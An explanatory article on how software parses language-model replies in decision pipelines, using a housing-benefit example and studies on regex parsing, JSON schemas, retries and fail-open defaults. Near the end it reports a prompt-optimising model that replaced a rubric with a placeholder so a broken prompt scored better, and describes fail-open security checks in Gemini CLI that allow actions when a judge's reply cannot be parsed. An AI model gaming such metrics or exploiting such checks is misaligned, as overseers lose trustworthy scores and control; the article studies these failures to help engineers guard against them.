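# Output parsing and restricted answers in language-model decision pipelines: effects on reliability and human review

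## How does a program act on what a language model says?

A decision pipeline is software that passes cases to a language model and acts on what the model returns. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software needs a specific value, such as a yes or a no, an amount, or a name from a list it already holds, so the pipeline needs code that turns the model's text into such a value. How developers write this code affects how often the pipeline decides wrongly and how many of its decisions people have to check.

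Suppose that a public agency runs a pipeline that reads claims for housing benefit and returns "approve" or "deny". A household qualifies if it has a current tenancy and an income of no more than £1,800 a month. One claim comes with a payslip for £1,260 and a tenancy agreement that runs until next March, so the right answer is to approve. The last step of the program looks something like this:

```
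if decision == "approve":
    pay(claim)
elif decision == "deny":
    send_refusal(claim)
```

Each test checks whether two strings of characters are identical. If the model replies "Approve" with a capital letter, or "I would approve this, provided the landlord confirms the address", both tests fail. A caseworker who read the second reply would ring the landlord, but the program does nothing with either reply because its developer wrote no code for replies that fail both tests.

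Replies vary like this because of the way a model produces text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the reply so far. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. For a given prompt, the probability of a whole reply of n tokens is the product of the steps:

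p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

After the housing claim, the model might give "approve" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "deny" 0.1, and other openings such as "Based", "The" and "I" a combined 0.4 (the figures are invented). If the software draws at random from that distribution, about four in ten replies begin with neither "approve" nor "deny". A developer can have the software always take the most probable token, which makes replies more alike but does not fix where the decision appears. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that, by default, the model can produce any token in its vocabulary at any point, including one that breaks the format.

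### One claim, three forms of answer

Asked an open question about the claim, a model might reply in prose:

> The payslip shows £1,260 a month, which is under the limit of £1,800, and the tenancy runs until March. I see no reason to deny this claim, so I would approve it.

The pipeline needs a parser, code that turns the model's text into values a program can use. The simplest parser for prose is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `\b(approve|deny)\b` matches either word wherever it stands alone. In the reply above, it matches "deny" first, so a parser that takes the first match returns "deny" even though the reply approves the claim. Taking the last match gives the correct answer. A reply with neither word would be a parse failure, an output from which the parser gets no usable value. Parse failures go unnoticed if nothing records them.

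Developers can also ask for a format that programs read more easily. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) writes data as named fields with values, and common programming languages have standard code for reading it. The prompt might tell the model to return only a JSON object with the fields `monthly_income`, `reason` and `decision`. The reply might be:

```
Here is my assessment of the claim:

{"monthly_income": "£1,260",
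 "reason": "Income is below the limit.",
 "decision": "Approved"}
```

The opening sentence is not JSON, so a strict JSON parser stops with an error at the first character. Even without that sentence, the income is text where the program expects a number, and "Approved" appears where it expects "approve". Google's older developer guide, *Structured output*, warns that a model asked for JSON may not produce "JSON and nothing but JSON".

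How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) tested several models on turning doctors' notes into JSON. The Mistral model returned the proper format every time, while the DeepSeek and Phi models consistently wrapped the object in a formatting tag. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage, reports in *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* that with some prompts up to half the JSON objects from Google's Gemini were invalid, despite a growing library of cleanup routines.

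The third form starts from a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and values that an output must have. For the housing claim it could be:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "monthly_income": {"type": "number"},
   "reason": {"type": "string"},
   "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "deny"]}
 },
 "required": ["monthly_income", "reason", "decision"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
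```

A required field is one that the output must contain. An enum is a field that accepts only values from a fixed list, here the two words on which the program branches. Under schema enforcement, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the schema as the model generates its reply, so that a completed output fits. The reply then looks like this:

```json
{"monthly_income": 1260,
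 "reason": "Income is below the limit of £1,800.",
 "decision": "approve"}
```

The program can read the `decision` field directly unless the output doesn't match the required format. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, lists safety refusals and replies cut off at the length limit among the cases where this may happen.

The enum also narrows the answer space, the set of outputs that the pipeline allows or can read. In prose, the model could have replied that the payslip was missing, but the `decision` field allows only two words. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the input does not support doing so. To permit it within a schema, a developer adds an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence" as a third entry in the enum, or `null` (JSON's marker for no value) as an alternative to a number in the income field. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*,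 shows how to allow `null` and warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

### Valid, correct and rightly acted on

Here is another output for the same claim, the one with the payslip for £1,260:

```json
{"monthly_income": 2160,
 "reason": "Income is above the limit of £1,800.",
 "decision": "deny"}
```

The model's output parses, since any JSON parser can read it. It is also valid, meaning that it fits the schema: the income is a number, the reason is a string and the decision is one of the two allowed words. But it is not correct, because the payslip does not show £2,160. The schema cannot catch this error because it allows any number as the income.

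Developers can add checks that a schema cannot express. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) gives the example of agreement between fields, which ordinary code has to test after the model has finished. Such a test would reject an object that paired an income of £1,260 with a denial on grounds of income. It would accept the object in this case, because the false income, the reason and the decision all agree, so only a comparison with the payslip would reveal the mistake.

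Whether the resulting action is right depends on the code and the people around the model as much as on the model's output. The model may correctly return "approve" and the program may still pay the money into a bank account that the claimant closed last year. A false denial does no harm if the agency sends every denial to a caseworker who opens the payslip and overturns the mistake.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured most of these properties separately. Li wrote 300 restaurant orders from templates, fixed the right object for each by hand-coded rules, and ran four openly available models on them. Each model worked once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider's schema enforcement as well. The schema had a `status` field with three values: accept the order, reject it for safety, or ask for clarification, the last of which is an escape value. With enforcement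 on, the results in per cent of orders were:

| Model | Fits the schema | Right status | Whole object correct | Accepted an order it should not have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 | 98.7 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 69.7 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 78.0 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 41.7 |

All four models have a perfect score for validity, so that column doesn't help distinguish the best from the worst. Even GPT-OSS, which almost always chose the right status, got some detail wrong in nearly a fifth of the orders. In a typical error of this kind, a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen3 returned two bowls with avocado. The equivalent in the benefits pipeline would be a correct approval with the wrong amount.

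Enforcement did help the weaker models. It raised Llama's share of valid outputs from 68.7% to 100% and cut its wrongful acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. Its share of fully correct objects rose from 31.7% to 36.0%, though this increase could be due to chance.

Li's rates should not be applied to other pipelines, because the orders are synthetic, the menu has seven items, and an object that omits a default size counts as a failure. But *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of gap on a larger scale. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the reply with a checked answer. GPT-5.4, first in the combined ranking, passed the schema check on 99.3% of records (weighted by schema complexity) and got 79.8% of the values right. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text,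 67.2% on text recognised from page images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

These figures probably overstate the errors that would matter to an agency. Singh and colleagues counted a value as right only if it matched exactly, so "United States" was marked wrong where the answer was "American". They also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it as low as the provider allowed. They work for a vendor, JigsawStack. But if a field allows only two words, a mismatch is a wrong decision, not a difference in phrasing. The providers do not claim to prevent such errors, and Google's current guide, *Structured outputs*, tells developers to validate the values in their own code before using them.

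### From pattern matching to enforced schemas

The first pipelines relied on instructions in the prompt, code that searched or repaired the reply, and repeated requests when those failed. On 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*), OpenAI announced a JSON mode at its developer conference. At launch, OpenAI promised valid JSON but not which fields it would contain. An object such as `{"answer": "looks fine"}` is valid JSON, but the benefits program can't use it.

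In a blog post headed *OpenAI*, the software developer Simon Willison recalls that the company's early JSON modes usually worked but could return output that did not match the schema or was not valid JSON. He adds that open-source tools such as jsonformer could already guarantee output that matched the schema, but only for models with public weights, because the tools had to intervene in the choice of each token.

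OpenAI brought schema enforcement to its commercial interface on 6 August 2024. In OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, a new model trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time, and enforcement by blocking tokens raised this to 100%. An older model, from June 2023, scored below 40%. Anthropic followed with a public beta on 14 November 2025 and general availability on 4 February 2026, according to its announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Google offers the same for Gemini, and the GDELT Project found the output "nearly flawless" as JSON after switching to it. In April 2026, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) described structured output as the default interface between language models and software.

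A malformed reply makes a JSON parser raise an error, and a developer who logs such errors can see that something went wrong. Enforcement prevents most of these errors, but not the false denial based on £2,160. The agency therefore needs to know how often its pipeline is wrong and who would notice. If no caseworker looks at denials, this one becomes an unreviewed error, a wrong decision that takes effect without a person having checked it. The claimant may then be the first person to compare the refusal letter with the payslip.

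## How does reading decisions out of free text go wrong?

A pipeline that reads free text can act wrongly even when the model's decision is correct, because the program receives only what the parser returns. The parser may find no value, or it may return one that the model never gave, which the program then acts on as it would on any other.

### Replies that yield nothing

Suppose the agency's prompt tells the model to end each reply with a line such as `CLAIM_DECISION: approve`, and the parser looks for this pattern:

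```
CLAIM_DECISION:\s*(approve|deny)
```

The part in brackets captures the decision, and `\s*` allows any amount of white space before it. The model ends its reply with "Claim Decision: approve". A caseworker would see no difference, but the pattern does not match because the reply has a space where the pattern has an underscore. Setting the pattern to ignore capitals would not fix this.

JSON replies fail on smaller details. Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025), in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, asked seven small models to turn 105 hospital notes into JSON and into two other common formats, XML and YAML. A typical faulty line of JSON was:

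```
"blood_pressure": 128/68,
```

JSON allows plain numbers without quotation marks but not values such as `128/68`, so a standard parser rejects the whole object, including every field the model filled in correctly. Other outputs had `300mg` without quotation marks, lacked a comma between two fields, or continued with a second object after the first. In YAML, where a colon separates a field's name from its value, the second colon in a line copied from the notes, such as `title: Chief Complaint: respiratory failure`, broke the output. The format made a large difference. When the prompt asked for all the data in a note, Qwen3-14B produced parseable JSON for 98.1% of notes and parseable XML for 43.0%.

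In 221 outputs, neither a direct parse nor a search for a marked code block found an object to read. Endless repetition caused 218 of these failures, including one in which the model wrote "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over. The search pattern requires the mark that closes the block, which a model stuck in a loop never writes. Narrower prompts, which asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics, made most outputs readable. Llama-3.1-8B's share of readable JSON outputs rose from 59.8% to 97.8%. But extraction failures of this kind made up 45.5% of the failures that remained under the narrow prompts, compared with 2.4% under the broad prompt.

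A reply can also stop too early. Developers cap the number of tokens a model may produce, and the length of replies varies enormously. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave models simple arithmetic. Microsoft's Phi-4 used 379 tokens per reply on average, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason at length, used 6,781. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of reasoning models fell from 72% to 44%, though some of that loss may come from missing reasoning rather than missing final answers. In the benefits pipeline, a truncated reply might end like this:

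> The payslip shows £1,260, so at first sight I would approve. However, the payslip is dated

The pattern that requires `CLAIM_DECISION` matches nothing here. The looser pattern `\b(approve|deny)\b` returns "approve", although the rest of the sentence might have changed the decision.

### Replies that yield the wrong value

The same loose pattern also fails on negation. It returns "approve" for "I would not approve this claim until the landlord confirms the address". Adding a rule that turns "not approve" into "deny" would also give the wrong answer, because the reply means that the claim needs more evidence, not that it should be denied.

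Some replies contain several answers. A model may correct itself:

> Decision: deny, as there is no payslip. Correction: the payslip is on page 3. Decision: approve.

Taking the last match works here, but it returns "deny" for "Decision: approve. Had the tenancy ended in January, the answer would have been deny." Model outputs often include the rejected option, either before or after the chosen one, so always taking the first or last match will sometimes record the wrong decision.

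Single-letter answers are more error-prone. If the prompt offers A for approve and B for deny, a developer might search for `\b([AB])\b`, which matches a capital A or B standing alone. One reply reads: "A tenancy agreement is on file, but the income of £2,160 is over the limit, so the answer is B." The first match is the article "A" at the start of the sentence, so the pipeline pays the claim instead of denying it.

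Numbers go wrong when the parser assumes English conventions. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a set of 250 school maths problems that exists in English and ten other languages. A widely used scoring function for this set finds the words that introduce the answer, deletes all commas, takes the last number and treats a dot as a decimal point. Many languages use the dot to separate thousands and the comma for decimals, and some use a space for thousands. Applied to incomes in the benefits pipeline, where the limit is £1,800, the function would return:

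| Income as the model writes it | Amount it means | Amount the function returns | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.160 | 2,160 | 2.16 | wrongly approved |
| 1260,00 | 1,260 | 126000 | wrongly denied |
| 1 260 | 1,260 | 260 | rightly approved, by luck |

The effect in the maths test was large even for a strong model. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. When Peter and colleagues changed only the answer-extraction function, the French score rose to 90.0% and the English score stayed the same. Correcting the translations of the questions then raised the French score to 98.4%. In Bengali, Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with the new function, mainly because the model had written its answers in Bengali digits.

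A program can test for a missing value with one line of code and count how often it occurs. It can also compare a captured value with the list of allowed ones, which would catch "approve." with a full stop or "B) Deny" where the list has "B". But if the parser returns "approve" for a reply containing a request for the landlord's confirmation, the value passes both tests. The only evidence of the error is then the original reply, which the pipeline may not keep. Badly written code can also turn missing values into wrong ones. For example, a line that returns "approve" if the word occurs in the reply and "deny" otherwise will deny every claim on which the model got stuck in a loop.

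### The security-log study

Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, found a case in which a parser missed every correct answer a model gave for one field. They retrained OpenSOC-AI, a system that classifies security log entries using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 450 labelled entries. For each entry, the model writes the type of threat, its severity and several other fields as free text. They ran it on 50 entries not seen in training and scored the same 50 outputs with two parsers.

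The strict parser ran a case-insensitive search for `THREAT_TYPE` and `SEVERITY`, the names used in the training template. The model wrote "Threat Type" and "Severity", so the parser found the severities but none of the threat types. It raised no error, and the scoring script counted each missing threat type as a wrong answer.

The tolerant parser accepted a space, an underscore or a hyphen between the two words. It also cut off the output where the model started writing a new log entry of its own. Finally, it merged detailed labels into 13 broad categories, so "SQL injection – union" counted as "SQL injection", an attack that sends unauthorized commands to a database.

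| Share of 50 outputs scored as right | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Type of threat | 0% | 76% |
| Severity | 58% | 58% |

Garware and Zisad conclude that the mismatch in field names is the sole cause of the gap. Both parsers read the same outputs from the same model. Severity, which Garware and Zisad use as a control, was the field that both parsers could find, and it got the same score from both.

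The mismatch certainly explains the 0%. A parser that finds no threat type in any output must score zero, whatever the model predicted, and a larger sample would not change this as long as the model kept writing the field name with a space. Some of the gain to 76% may come from more generous marking, because the tolerant parser also merged categories. Two of the categories pool several variants, SQL injection with eight entries and Windows threats with five, and the tolerant parser scored all 13 entries as right. If all 13 were scored as right only because of merging, and merging affected no other entries, the accuracy without it would be 50%. The severity results cannot show how much merging mattered, since severity has only four levels and no variants to merge. Parsing the same outputs a third time, with tolerant field names but no merging, would show how much each change contributed.

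Every category scored either 100% or 0%. The model apparently failed on all four entries for each of reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on other sites). Garware and Zisad attribute this to the similar traces these attacks leave in a log, but a fault in the merging rules could produce the same pattern. The evaluation counted "SSH brute force" (four out of four right) separately from "brute force" (none out of four), although the study's published list of categories contains only brute force.

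With 50 entries, an observed accuracy of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 63% to 86%. The original OpenSOC-AI reported 68% for threat types. The strict parser could not have produced that figure from outputs like these, so either the original script worked differently or the retrained model had changed its format. Even if the model's true accuracy were only 50%, the strict parser would have made it look useless because of an underscore.

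A parser can also credit a model with answers it did not give, so Garware and Zisad go too far in advising readers to treat accuracy figures from such parsers as lower bounds. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found scores both above and below the true level. The parser raised Apertus 8B's score by 5.8 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, though errors in the reference labels may account for some of that.

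### How often parsers fail

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 openly available models on 15 benchmarks and told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A regular expression then searched for those words. To determine which replies were actually correct, they used another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to compare each reply with the reference answer. Eleven people checked 3,212 of these judgements and agreed with 97.5% of them.

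The table gives the percentage of replies from some of the models in which the parser found no answer. ARC-Challenge and GPQA are multiple-choice science tests. CoQA consists of questions about a passage, GSM8K of school maths problems, and MATH of competition maths problems. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | CoQA | GSM8K | MATH |
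|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 5.0 | 36.4 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.1 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.3 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 97.6 | 83.0 | 41.4 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

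Larger models usually follow the format better, but Llama-3 70B has one of the best records of following it on CoQA and the worst on MATH. The study capped all replies at 2,048 tokens, but truncation cannot explain most of Llama's failures on MATH. There, 71.5% of its replies were ones that the parser could not read but Nemotron judged correct, so the parser missed answers that were there. Testing the parser on CoQA's questions about passages would not have revealed this problem.

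Replies that the parser could read caused even more trouble. On the multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average, only 0.5 of them from parse failures. The rest came from answers that the parser captured but the scoring code did not recognise, for instance because the model wrote out more than the letter. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about passages, with almost no parse failures. In a benefits pipeline, comparing each captured value with the list of allowed values would expose many such cases, unless the program treats everything other than "approve" as a denial.

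The models in this study are fairly small by current standards, and stronger ones may follow a simple instruction about the last line more reliably. A pipeline's failure rate still has to be measured on its own cases, because the same model had a failure rate of 0.0% on one kind of question and 92.1% on another.

### Why uneven failures mislead

A parser can reverse the ranking of models if it fails more often for some than for others. On MATH, Llama-3 70B lost 73.1 points and fell 16 places among the 36 models because of the parser, while Llama-3 8B lost 19.8 points and moved up slightly. An agency choosing between the two on these scores could have bought the weaker model. In the security-log study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 88% for threat types under the tolerant rules, 12 points more than the small model. With the small model's score of 0% under the strict parser, the lead would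 have seemed to be 88 points.

The same problem arises across languages. With the original number-parsing function, DeepSeek R1 scored 90.8% in French and GPT-5 scored 80.0%. After Peter and colleagues changed the function, DeepSeek R1 still scored 90.8%, but GPT-5 scored 90.0%. Almost all of the original gap came from differences in how the two models punctuate large numbers.

Failures can also be more common in one type of case. Neveditsin and colleagues found that physicians' notes were harder to parse than nursing notes, even after adjusting for length. Physicians' notes pack many laboratory values into short strings of numbers, units and symbols, which are easy to get wrong in JSON. Discharge summaries were the longest notes, but they follow a regular template and parsed better than their length would suggest. The effect was small, and the study did not check whether the extracted values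 were true.

For a benefits agency, the hard cases might be claimants with several jobs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 claims involve one job and 100 involve several, and that the model decides 95% of the simple claims and 60% of the complicated ones correctly. The parser fails on 1% of the simple claims and 40% of the complicated ones, equally often for right and wrong decisions. The model's true accuracy is then 91.5%. It appears to be 92.8% if the developer leaves out the unreadable replies, because more of the complicated claims are dropped, and 88.2% if the developer counts those replies as errors. The overall failure rate of 4.9% does not show that two in five people with several jobs received no decision.

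Reporting parse failures separately from wrong answers, broken down by model, language and type of case, would expose most of these problems, but not the replies that the parser misread.

### Tolerant patterns

A tolerant pattern handles variation that the developer has already seen. Accepting a space, hyphen or underscore in a field name takes almost no effort and rarely creates a new error, because few replies contain "threat type" followed by a colon except to label that field. Rules about values are riskier. Garware and Zisad required the right category's keyword to appear in the predicted text before they counted a prediction as right, but they did not measure how often this accepted a wrong one. For example, "path traversal rather than SQL injection" contains both keywords, so it would pass this check even if the right category were SQL injection.

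The improved number function has the same trade-off. Peter and colleagues dropped the requirement that the answer follow a fixed phrase and took the last number in the reply, removing two zeros after a comma or a dot as if they were cents. This worked well on their test, where every answer is a whole number, but they warn against using it unchanged elsewhere. In the benefits pipeline, the function would read "The income is £1,260, which is below the limit of £1,800" as an income of £1,800.

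Srivastava and colleagues arranged their parsing rules in order of reliability. Their prompt asked for the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a mathematical typesetting command, and the parser looked there first. If it found nothing, it searched for phrases such as "The answer is", then for blocks of code, and finally applied rules to the last line. They developed these rules from more than 5,000 responses and report that extraction succeeded in 98.7% of cases. This order limits errors because the loosest rules apply only when the more reliable ones fail. But the loosest rules will often extract something from a truncated reply, so the developer gets a wrong value that looks normal instead of a parse failure that could have been counted. If the parser records which rule produced each value, the developer can at least inspect the doubtful ones separately.

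### A second model as reader

A developer can use another model to extract the decision from a reply instead of writing more patterns. This reader model can interpret "I would not approve this" as a rejection and ignore options that the reply only discusses. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small reader model, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled replies. It receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, and returns a probability that the reply is right. They also tested an arrangement that uses less computation because the reader model handles only the replies that the regular expression cannot parse. The table shows the percentage of replies on which each method agreed with the reference labels.

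| Type of task | Pattern only | Reader after parse failures | Reader for every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Maths | 87.3 | 89.9 | 93.9 |

Using a second model to read only the replies that the pattern failed to parse gave between about a seventh and two fifths of the improvement that came from using it on every reply. The rest came from replies that the pattern had apparently parsed without error, so a developer who calls the second model only after a parse failure will miss most of the errors it could have corrected.

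These percentages overstate how accurate a reader would be in a live pipeline, because the reader in the test was given the correct answer and only had to judge whether the reply matched it. The benefits pipeline has no reference answer, so the reader has to work out which decision the reply expresses, and that is harder when the reply expresses none. If the reader may return only "approve" or "deny", it will assign one of them to "I would not approve this claim until the landlord confirms the address", and the pipeline will act on a decision that no model made from the evidence.

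A model used to read replies can also do worse than a regular expression. Without special training, Qwen-3 0.6B agreed with the labels on 50.2% of ARC-Challenge replies, about as good as a coin toss, while the regular expression agreed on 89.0%. The trained reader also did worse on replies by Ministral-3 3B to the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, agreeing with the labels 56.7% of the time, against 80.0% for the regular expression. Long replies are difficult even for a large model. Of the human checkers' disagreements with Nemotron, 22% involved replies with several valid intermediate steps or partial answers.

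A reader that writes text also needs a parser. Nemotron had to end each judgement with "Final answer: True" or "Final answer: False", and another pattern then had to search for that phrase. The small trained reader avoids this extra parsing by producing a number, and constrained decoding avoids it by limiting the reader to a few permitted words.

To learn how often any of these methods misreads a reply, someone has to compare a random sample of replies with the values the program received. If a person checks 500 and finds no error, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, since a rate of 0.6% would produce a clean sample only about one time in twenty. An agency with 100,000 claims a year could still have up to 600 misread decisions. The error rate for difficult cases is much less certain, because the sample includes fewer of them. If one claim in ten involves several jobs, the sample contains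 only about 50 such claims, and finding no errors in those 50 is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

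## What should happen to an output that cannot be read?

When the parser cannot extract a value from the model's reply about a claim, the program can drop the claim, substitute a default decision, query the model again, use a second model to repair the text, or send the claim to a caseworker. Each option can introduce a different error, and some of these errors are much easier to notice than others.

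| Response | Error it can introduce | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | The household gets no decision, and the agency's figures leave out some of the hardest claims | The claimant, after a long wait |
| Substitute a default | The program acts on a decision that no model made | The claimant if the default is "deny", probably nobody if it is "approve" |
| Ask again | A decision replaces a refusal or a request for evidence | Someone who reads the earlier attempts |
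| Repair the text | The second model adds a decision that the reply did not contain | Someone who compares the repair with the reply |
| Send it to a person | The caseworker makes a mistake or takes too long | A colleague or the claimant |

### Dropped cases

If the program skips an unreadable reply, the household receives neither a payment nor a refusal it could appeal. Skipping replies can also bias the agency's statistics, because the remaining replies may not be typical. In a test from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B suggested travel destinations for 20 personas. The first parser could read only 3 of the 20 replies, which gave 13 destinations per persona. A more tolerant parser read all 20 and found an average of 23.9, so the three replies were probably not typical.

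*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which compares simulated and real survey answers, reports accuracy both with invalid replies excluded and with them counted as wrong. If the two figures are close, excluding those replies has hardly changed the score. In a benefits pipeline, however, the claimants whose cases produced invalid replies would still be waiting for a decision.

### The arithmetic of retries

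Suppose that 80% of replies are valid and that each attempt is independent of the others. The program always makes a first call, needs a second with probability 0.2, a third with probability 0.04, and so on. If p is the share of valid replies, the mean number of calls is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

which is 1.25 for p = 0.8. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.2³ = 0.008, so three attempts would leave 800 of 100,000 claims unread. Retries get expensive when valid replies are rare. In an example from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B fitted the required grammar. At that rate, one usable output takes 250 calls on average.

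The figure of 800 is too low if some claims are harder to read than others. Suppose the 80% is an average over two groups. In the first, 90% of claims involve one job and yield valid replies 85% of the time. In the second, 10% involve several jobs and yield valid replies 35% of the time. After three attempts, 0.3% of the simple claims and 27.5% of the complicated ones still have no valid reply. That makes about 3,050 of 100,000 claims, almost four times the number calculated by assuming that attempts fail independently.

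Failures cluster like this in real data. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests how well models produce random samples, allowed up to five retries per call. On its text and code tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed a retry in 10.9% of calls and averaged 1.406 attempts per valid sample. These figures imply that a call that had failed once needed nearly four more attempts on average, compared with about 1.1 if attempts were independent.

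A retry often does not fix the cause of the failure. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt will usually produce the same faulty reply. A low token limit also applies to every attempt. In *STEMGym* (2026), where models operate a simulated electron microscope, GPT-5 mini could not reliably fit its answer into 1,024 tokens, and the retries failed in the same way.

Telling the model what went wrong can help, provided that the message identifies the right problem. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because the model wrapped its JSON in code-block marks. After an error message, it produced valid output in 240 cases on the second attempt and in 451 by the fourth. In the other 24, one field was over its length limit on every attempt. The first error message reported only that the text was not JSON, so in 23 of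 these cases the model received the length error just once before its attempts ran out. The study suggests removing the marks before checking the output, so that the first message mentions the length, but it did not test this.

### What repeated attempts filter out

Retrying until a reply is valid also changes which decisions the program receives. If the prompt stays the same, this procedure is what statisticians call rejection sampling, and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) sets out the result. The accepted replies follow the model's own distribution, conditional on validity. For any valid reply y,

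P(y | valid) = P(y) / P(valid)

Suppose a tenancy agreement ended last month and the file contains no renewal. The model outputs a request for the renewal 80% of the time, "approve" 15% of the time and "deny" 5% of the time. A program that retries until it gets "approve" or "deny" will approve this claim 75% of the time (0.15/0.20) and deny it 25% of the time. It will never report that a document is missing, even though that is the model's most common output. Even with a limit of three attempts, the program gets a decision 48.8% of the time. If each retry adds an error message requiring one of the two words, the prompt changes, so these probabilities no longer apply exactly, and the model may become more likely to output a decision.

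*UnpredictaBench* discards refusals together with malformed outputs and states that its retries do not bias the results. That is true only if the aim is to measure the model's distribution among valid outputs. For the agency, the refusals may be the replies that matter most. A safer parser would treat "cannot decide" and "document missing" as separate outcomes, and the program would retry only after formatting errors. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a system for diagnosing rare diseases, gives every model one field for abstaining and another for the reason, and later steps take the abstention into account.

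### Defaults when a model screens or grades

Suppose the agency has a second model check each approval for signs of fraud before paying, and give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A fail-open program treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" and pays the claim unscreened. The claimant has no reason to complain, so the error may surface only in an audit. A fail-closed program treats an unreadable verdict as "unsafe" and blocks the payment, and an honest claimant will probably call the agency when the money doesn't arrive.

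Fail-open checks exist in widely used software. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, has an optional check in which a model judges whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that the check returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if it does not parse or if the request to the model fails. Five of the six paths through the code allow the action. Two later guards would block the action if the check raised an error, but it returns an ordinary "allow" for every failure instead.

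Weng and colleagues found a similar gap in STORM, a system that writes research articles. STORM asks a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a topic is appropriate, but the code only checks whether the reply starts with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

A study of 40 popular open-source systems found 146 gaps where the code passes a failure on as a default or a normal result. The security risk from most of them seems small. Only 23 were technically exploitable, and stricter handling of failures would have helped against just one of those attacks. But the screening excluded features that users have to switch on, such as Gemini CLI's check, and failures that only lowered the quality of a result. A benefits agency would care about some of those lower-quality results, because a wrongful denial can do serious harm without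 any attack.

*PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding assistants for confidential data, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds or returns invalid JSON or an unrecognised verdict. It is designed this way because a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. This argument is weaker for benefits decisions, where failing closed could stop a household's payment and leave it unable to pay its rent.

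Assigning a default score to output that contains no rating can make a broken system look better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic loop for improving a prompt that told a model to rate code from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the prompt, and the program kept whichever version brought the ratings closest to human ones. In one round, the second model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose without ratings, and the parser recorded a 3 for each response. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points because the human ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the model had given before. The program selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

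A default can also corrupt the reference answers. In another of Wahi's pipelines, the code that imported reviewers' feedback labelled a contract clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. The optimising model then deleted correct tax rules from its prompt to match the false label. Wahi's account is a field report on proprietary systems, so outsiders cannot check it, but the failure it describes does not require an unusual setup.

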